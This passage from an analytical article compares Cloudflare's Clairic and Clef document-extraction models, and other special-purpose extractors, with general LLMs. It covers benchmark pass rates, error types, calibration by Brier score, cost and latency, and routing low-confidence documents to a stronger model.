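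Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, has measured the same effect. Its AA-Paperclip benchmark consists of 1,500 private documents, including invoices, receipts, CVs and research papers. For each one, a model makes five decisions and extracts ten facts, and it passes only if all 15 answers are right.

Drex Max v1.1, a decision model from Nace AI, got 97% of the answers right but passed only 63% of the documents. Independent errors would give about the same pass rate over 15 answers (0.97¹⁵ ≈ 63%). Claude Haiku 5.5, an LLM running at its highest reasoning setting, scored only 2 points higher on answers (99%) but 29 points higher on documents (92%).

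Drex Max was better at extracting facts than making decisions. It got all ten facts right on 88% of documents, but all five decisions right on only 71%. If the errors were independent, that works out to about 98.7% accuracy per fact and 93.4% per decision. Artificial Analysis describes decision models as choosing from fixed options, so the facts may have come with candidate answers. That would make the task easier than Clairic's, because Clairic has to produce the value itself.

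### Outside tests of Cloudflare's models

Artificial Analysis published these results on 8 November, ten days before the redesigned Clairic came out. It mentions Clef but not Clairic. Local Model Watch and technews describe the November release but report no accuracy tests of their own, so the evidence for Clairic's accuracy still comes mainly from Cloudflare's table. Outsiders could easily check part of that table, since the weights are free to download and the receipts in CORD and SROIE include the correct answers.

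Clef passed only 36% of the AA-Paperclip documents. Artificial Analysis also asked models the same questions in different forms, for example with the options reordered or a yes/no question negated. Clef chose the same answer across all forms on 67% of questions, compared with 99% for Baseten's Mammoth 27B.

Clairic does a different job, but the same team made both models. A developer can run a similar test on Clairic by asking for the "total", the "amount due" and the "amount payable" from the same fifty invoices. If the answers differ on invoices that show only one amount, the wording of the schema affects the results more than it should.

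### What benchmarks find about general LLMs

LLMs are now very good at filling in a fixed schema. Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks* scores models out of 10 on single pipeline steps. On turning text into structured output, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 10.0, and the median of 28 models was 9.24. On breaking a text into separate facts, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, got 7.69, and the median was 6.93.

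Fronset points out that a program checking the schema can reject a badly formed record but can't detect a wrong or missing fact. Clairic's guarantee has the same limit. In the fact test, the model had to decide for itself what counted as a fact and when the list was complete. Reading an invoice is much closer to the schema test, in which LLMs did well, so the gap between the two scores doesn't mean that LLMs often put wrong totals in valid records.

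An LLM can also fail to give a usable answer. In Fronset's *Best Models for Structured Data & Fact Extraction* (September 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest quality score for predefined fields (9.78) but answered on only 77% of attempts. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 9.67 but answered on only 40%. MiniMax M3's structured output needed repair on a quarter of attempts. Newer models have since replaced several of these, but a developer comparing an LLM with Clairic should still count failed requests as well as wrong values.

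Some wrong values are especially hard to catch. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* tests models on artificial financial letters with known answers and sorts the mistakes by type. One type is a number wrong by a power of ten because the model ignored the table's units. If the heading reads "in thousands" and the cell reads 1,250, the right value is 1,250,000. A model that returns 1,250 has given a valid number, and its character offsets would point to the right cell. Mantle also counts wrong signs, dates off by up to three days, and values for fields that the letter doesn't mention.

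Separating errors by type is more useful than giving a single accuracy figure, because some mistakes are much more expensive than others. If Clairic returns null for a total that is on the invoice, somebody has to look it up, but if it returns the wrong total, the company may pay that amount. Cloudflare's table counts both as wrong.

The scoring rules can also change a result by several points. Mantle ignores endings such as "Ltd" when it compares company names and allows small differences in numbers. A stricter rule would mark "Acme" wrong if the answer key had "Acme Ltd", though most accounting programs could match the supplier either way.

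### Special-purpose extractors or general LLMs

The best argument for special-purpose extractors is that they can do the job with far less computing power. The *Arctic-Extract Technical Report* (2025) presents a model that can process documents of up to 125 pages on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In its developers' tests, it matched or beat models with over 400 billion parameters. *GLiNER2* (2025) describes a smaller extractor that also takes a schema and can run without a graphics card. Its developers call its accuracy competitive. General LLMs have improved a great deal since these papers were published.

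Special-purpose models also do better on speed and cost in recent independent figures. Across all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index, Drex Max took 275 milliseconds per task and cost $102 per million tasks. GPT-6 Luna took 11.3 seconds and cost $1,530, and Claude Haiku 5.5 took 32.7 seconds and cost $6,240.

Clairic's cost advantage is probably smaller. It costs as much per token as Clef, the most expensive decision model in the comparison at $859 per million tasks. If Clairic used as many tokens as Clef, it would cost 44% less than GPT-6 Luna.

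The evidence of accuracy is stronger for general LLMs. GPT-6 Luna passed 86% of the AA-Paperclip documents and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 92%, while no decision model in that round passed more than 63%. Most of this gap comes from the decisions, which Clairic isn't meant to make. But to pass 92%, Haiku must have got all ten facts right on at least that share of documents, compared with 88% for Drex Max, so it was also at least 4 points better at extraction.

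Those 4 points can be worth more than the difference in price. If a wrong document costs $2.50 to fix, getting 4 more right per hundred saves 10 cents per document. Haiku costs about 0.6 cents more than Drex Max for an average task in the index. Even if a long document cost ten times as much to process, Haiku would be cheaper overall. A special-purpose model makes more sense when someone is waiting for the answer, or when ordinary code can catch most of the mistakes.

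A company could run Drex Max on every document and send the 10% with the lowest confidence to Haiku. At the average prices above, this would cost $102 + $624 = $726 per million tasks, 88% less than using Haiku for all of them. Clairic could be used the same way, but the total would depend on its price.

The saving depends on whether most of the mistakes are in that 10%. Artificial Analysis measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Artificial Analysis multiplies the probabilities of the 15 answers to get a document's confidence, and a developer can do the same with Clairic's fields. If ten fields each have a confidence of 0.98, the document's confidence is 0.82, so a document can need checking even when every field looks safe.

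Clef's Brier score on the documents was 0.27. Clef passed 36% of them, and giving every document a confidence of 0.36 would have produced a better score of 0.23. Clef's confidence scores were therefore worse than a constant for deciding which documents to trust. Liquid AI reports an average calibration error of 1.2 points for d1.2 over 22,505 questions, but Cloudflare's table for Clairic counts only right and wrong answers. Before sending only the doubtful documents to an LLM, a company would need to check that Clairic's mistakes come with low confidence.
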